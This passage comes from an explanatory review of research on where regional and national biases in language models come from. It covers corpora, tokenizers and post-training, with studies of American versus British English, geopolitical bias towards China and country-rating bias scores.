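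Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, made smaller changes to the data. They took OLMo 2 models at an early point in training, edited the next batch of text and trained on it again. To stop a model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they replaced the documents in the batch that mention both Paris and France. This changed less than 5% of the documents and reduced accuracy on the targeted facts, but it was still 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which was 17% to 44% of the batch.

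Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the experiment could rule out that the edits had made the models worse at everything, which a correlation can't do. The experiment also showed that documents mentioning both terms are only part of the cause, which Nadkarni and colleagues probably would not have discovered by counting those documents.

Both of these experiments changed text about places. Mukherjee and colleagues changed where the text came from, but Kenyan newspapers write mostly about Kenya, so the subject of the text changed too. To separate the effects of origin and subject, someone could train one model on Kenyan journalism and another on foreign coverage that mentions Kenya the same number of times, then test both on Kenyan tweets that name no place or person. If the first model did better, the reason would have to be something about how Kenyans write.

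## At what stage of building a model does a regional preference appear?

Dunn and colleagues tested OPT and BLOOM after pretraining alone. Most current models have also gone through post-training, and many use a tokenizer that another developer designed. Either could add, weaken or strengthen a regional preference, so the comparison of OPT and BLOOM describes only the pretrained models that chatbots are built from.

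To find out when a preference appears, researchers have to measure it at every stage. Nayeem and Rafiei did this for American and British English in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*. They collected 1,813 matched pairs of American and British words. Of these pairs, 1,538 differ in spelling, like "color" and "colour", and 275 are different words, like "elevator" and "lift".

### How American are the corpora?

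Nayeem and Rafiei counted both forms of each spelling and vocabulary pair in six pretraining corpora. The American form's average share ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in BookCorpus for the spelling pairs, and from 61% to 75% for the vocabulary pairs.

Word pairs miss differences in grammar and phrasing, so the researchers also built a broader measure, DiAlign. It takes the runs of two to five words in a text and looks up how common each one is in American and in British books:

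score of a phrase = log₂(American frequency / British frequency) × weight

The weight is the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum, multiplied by 1.5 if the phrase contains one of the listed words. If "at the weekend" is four times as common in British books, the logarithm is −2 and the weight is 3/5, so the phrase adds 1.2 to the text's British total. The larger total shows whether the text leans American or British. DiAlign distinguished 1,500 HuffPost and BBC news passages with 93% accuracy, though those outlets differ in more than nationality. By this measure, the six corpora are 72% to 80% American.

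Whether that share is too high depends on which populations it is compared with. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so an American share of around 80% would be unsurprising if only those two countries wrote in English. But schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia mostly follow British conventions, and together those countries have far more people than the United States.

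### Do tokenizers split British forms into more pieces?

Nayeem and Rafiei tested nine tokenizers and found that nearly all use more tokens for British English than for American English. GPT-4's tokenizer uses an average of 2.73 tokens for the American spellings and 2.86 for the British ones, a difference of about 5%. For the vocabulary pairs, the averages are 2.27 and 2.64, a difference of 16%. The exception is the tokenizer of Velvet, an Italian model, which uses very slightly fewer tokens for British spellings.

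Part of the spelling gap may come from length, since "colour", "travelled" and "programme" all have more letters than their American equivalents. Because extra tokens can raise or lower a text's perplexity, the gap does not show which spelling a model assigns higher probability to.

### Do models prefer American forms when the content is the same?

To test this, Nayeem and Rafiei put each form into the same short sentence, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", and compared a model's loss on the two sentences. This holds fixed almost everything that varies between tweets from different countries, including topic, names and the rest of the grammar. They kept only pairs with equal token counts, so token count could not cause a difference in loss per token.

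To check that the meaning stayed the same, they compared the numbers that the models computed for each sentence. In the final layer, the two versions had a similarity of 0.989 out of a maximum of 1. The similarity was 0.928 when they altered some letters instead and 0.814 for unrelated sentences.

The researchers tested one pretrained and one post-trained model from each of five families. All ten had a higher loss on the British sentences. The table shows the gap in loss per token and the equivalent increase in perplexity.

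| Family | Gap after pretraining | Extra perplexity | Gap after post-training | Extra perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.189 | 21% | 0.264 | 30% |
| StableLM | 0.210 | 23% | 0.400 | 49% |
| Ministral | 0.213 | 24% | 0.234 | 26% |
| Gemma | 0.226 | 25% | 0.340 | 40% |
| Falcon3 | 0.303 | 35% | 0.420 | 52% |

The preference therefore exists before post-training begins. On average, the gap after pretraining is a little over two-thirds the size of the gap after post-training. Comparisons within a model family are more reliable than comparisons between families, because the number of sentence pairs that passed the token test ranged from 1,008 for Llama to 2,350 for StableLM and Falcon3.

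According to the paper, every model had a higher loss on the British sentence in 100% of the pairs. That looks too consistent, because the full list gives "esthetic" and "dialog" as the American forms, and many Americans write "aesthetic" and "dialogue". Perhaps the strict test happened to exclude pairs like these.

The percentages are also large because the sentences are short. In a five-token sentence, a gap of 0.2 nats per token adds up to 1 nat, which means the model assigns the American spelling about 2.7 times the probability of the British one. If one token in 100 of a British text carried a 1-nat penalty, the text's perplexity would rise by only about 1%. By comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues' models had perplexities at least 43% higher on another continent's news than the local model did.

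A preference for American spelling can't explain the main skew in OPT and BLOOM either, because both model families fit Britain well and India badly, even though Indians mostly use British spellings.

### Did post-training data widen the gap?

Post-training data lean American too. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 21 public datasets of sample instructions, conversations and human preferences, and found 28.9 million uses of the words on their list, 76% of them American. The American share ranged from 65% in Databricks Dolly to 90% in WizardLM.

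Nayeem and Rafiei decline to conclude that such data widened the gap in all five families. They compared finished models, and each developer had changed both the data and the training method between the two versions. The public datasets may also differ from what the developers used, since large companies usually keep their post-training data private.

Post-training could widen the gap without any American text. It often makes a model more confident, so that probable words become even more probable. Suppose a pretrained model gives "color" twice the probability of "colour". If post-training had the effect of squaring every probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1, "color" would become four times as probable as "colour", and the gap in loss between the two spellings would double. To separate these explanations, someone could post-train the same model twice, once on ordinary data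 and once on a copy of that data with British spellings and vocabulary.

The preference also appears in what chatbots write. The researchers gave ten models 300 encyclopedic questions and asked for answers in English. Between 69% and 79% of each model's answers leaned American. When the researchers asked for British English instead, GPT-4o's share fell from 79% to 45%. The share for StableLM-2, a small model from a British company, fell only from 74% to 70%. StableLM-2 may just be bad at following instructions, since its answers averaged 83 words when asked for English, though the researchers had requested 50.

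### Can a copied tokenizer carry a preference to another model?

StableLM-2's developer is British, but the model's way of splitting British words comes from OpenAI. Its tokenizer splits every word on Nayeem and Rafiei's list exactly as GPT-4's does, and the 100,256 tokens in the base vocabulary the two tokenizers share have the same IDs.

Developers often borrow an existing tokenizer and rarely document why. *Beyond Text Compression* (2025) describes a broad consensus that a model and its tokenizer should be trained on the same kind of data, and suggests that some developers borrow one anyway because designing and testing a new tokenizer is expensive.

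*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a test of OLMo 2's vocabulary, which comes from the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A small model scored 60.6 on a set of standard tasks with this vocabulary and 59.8 with the tokenizer of the first OLMo, a modified version of the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that Llama 3's vocabulary also builds on OpenAI's.

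A developer who reuses an existing tokenizer inherits the effects of the data it was trained on, however different the new model's own corpus is. Byte-pair encoding merges the most frequent pairs first, so the order of the merges reflects which pairs were common in the tokenizer's training text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this order to infer what data several tokenizers were trained on, and estimated that about 60% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was computer code.

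Separate model families can therefore develop the same preference without sharing a corpus. Similar tokenizers can't explain the skew that OPT and BLOOM share, because the two models' vocabularies are very different. This explanation would matter more in a similar comparison of Llama 3 and OLMo 2, whose tokenizers are related. Comparing them would remove one mismatch, but if both models had the same skew, the tokenizer would be another possible cause.

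The effect is probably modest, since changing the tokenizer usually made little difference to relative fit in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments.

### Does post-training favour some countries over others?

Most research on when a regional preference appears measures how models answer questions or choose between countries, not how well they fit the language of people in those countries. A model can predict Nigerian English well and still give survey answers closer to Americans' than to Nigerians'.

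*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) is the closest study to measuring how well models fit each population's language. It tested models on transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain obvious clues. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian, and the models had to name the word from the conversation. Before post-training, Llama 2 was right about 5% of the time and Mistral about 8%, and scores differed by only about 1 percentage point between the three varieties of English. After training on sample instructions, one version of Mistral improved by 36 points on the American games, 28 on the Nigerian ones and 20 on the Indian ones. Across all the models, the largest gap between varieties was 17 points.

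The pretrained models may still have been better at some of the three varieties than others. A model that rarely responds by naming a word will score badly whichever variety the players use, so post-training may have revealed an existing gap. Perplexity avoids this problem because it measures how well a model predicts text, which is what pretraining trains it to do. By that measure, OPT and BLOOM already fit some populations better than others.

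The same study has evidence for both stages. On 245 survey questions, the pretrained models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, while the post-trained models agreed more with Americans. But when Ryan and colleagues used perplexity to rank countries on questions such as which has the best flag, each model's ranking stayed close to that of the pretrained model it came from. This was true even of Starling, which was trained with a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers. The reward model ranked countries much as Americans did in a Gallup poll, yet training with it did not give Starling that ranking. The researchers think post-training leaves a preference unchanged if the post-training examples don't cover the subject.

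Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that geopolitical bias starts in post-training. They gave pretrained and post-trained models from seven developers short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order to cancel out any preference for a particular role or position. The pretrained version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral about China, with log-odds of −0.15. The post-trained version had log-odds of +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. After post-training, models from all three Western developers shifted against China and models from three of the four Chinese developers shifted towards it, but only Qwen clearly favoured China.

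Some of the other pretrained models were less neutral than the paper's summary suggests. Excluding one outlier, the lowest value was −0.73, which means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a pretrained model may have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. That objection is weaker for Qwen, whose pretrained version gave 99.8% of its probability to the two permitted answers and still showed almost no preference.

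*Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about a different behavior, in which a user's location affects answers that it shouldn't. The researchers tried to remove the behavior with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. In Qwen3-8B, the problem appeared in 12.80% of cases before fine-tuning and 12.88% after, and Llama 3.1 barely improved. The paper concludes that pretraining had fixed the behavior in place. But the Llama model was already a chatbot, so its earlier post-training could be responsible, and a light method may fail to remove a behavior regardless of which training stage produced it.

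Post-training can also make a model fairer in one respect and less fair in another. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions whose answers differ by country, such as the emergency phone number, without naming a country. The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. When the questions were in languages other than English, 50% of responses gave the American answer, although it matched the correct local answer only 26% of the time.

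Post-trained models gave the American answer more often than pretrained ones, but they treated countries that share a language more evenly. Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute both changes to longer answers. For example, a Korean who asks for the country's phone code may get the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Listing several answers helps small countries that a single answer would leave out, but the list usually includes the United States too. American bias rose more in models whose lists of answers grew more after post-training (correlation 0.95).

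### What do tests of deployed models measure?

Many tests of deployed models ask them to choose between regions when there is no good reason to. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten chatbots 100 such questions, including whether to interview a job candidate from India or one from the UK. GPT-3.5 picked a region 95 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times. The researchers ran the tests in mid-2024, so the results are out of date. The score also counts every choice as bias, so a chatbot that chose India half the time and the UK half the time would get the worst possible score without favouring either.

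Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, tested newer systems. They studied six decision models, which assign probabilities to a list of options instead of writing text. Among other things, they asked each model to rate the people of 2,000 places for intelligence, morality and three other qualities, on a scale from 0 to 9.9. A fair model should give every place about the same rating. They calculated a bias score for each quality:

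bias score = ρ × average deviation × (share of questions answered)²

Here ρ is the rank correlation between a place's rating and its infant mortality, which is used as a proxy for poverty. The average deviation is how far the ratings typically are from their mean. A negative score means the model rates poorer places lower. All six models had negative scores on all five qualities.

Four of the six models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Gemma. With the most detailed prompts, these four scored between −0.45 and −0.84 on intelligence, while the Qwen and Gemma models they came from scored −0.50 and −0.73. Wongso and colleagues conclude that the bias is largely inherited. The scores don't show that the bias began in pretraining, though, because the Gemma model had already gone through post-training.

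OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored only −0.05 on intelligence because it rated almost everywhere about 5.0. The small differences between its ratings still tracked infant mortality, so it seems to be only a partial exception. It also declined to answer 8.8% of the intelligence questions.

For example, suppose two models' ratings both have a correlation of −0.7 with infant mortality. The first model answers every question, and its ratings typically lie 0.9 points from their mean, so the formula gives it a score of −0.63. The second answers 91% of the questions, and its ratings typically lie 0.08 points from their mean, so it scores −0.05. The second model looks almost unbiased, although its ranking of rich and poor places is just as skewed.

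A rating near 5.0 for every city also doesn't measure how well GPT-6 Luna would predict a tweet from Manila. Measuring that would require the model's token probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely release.
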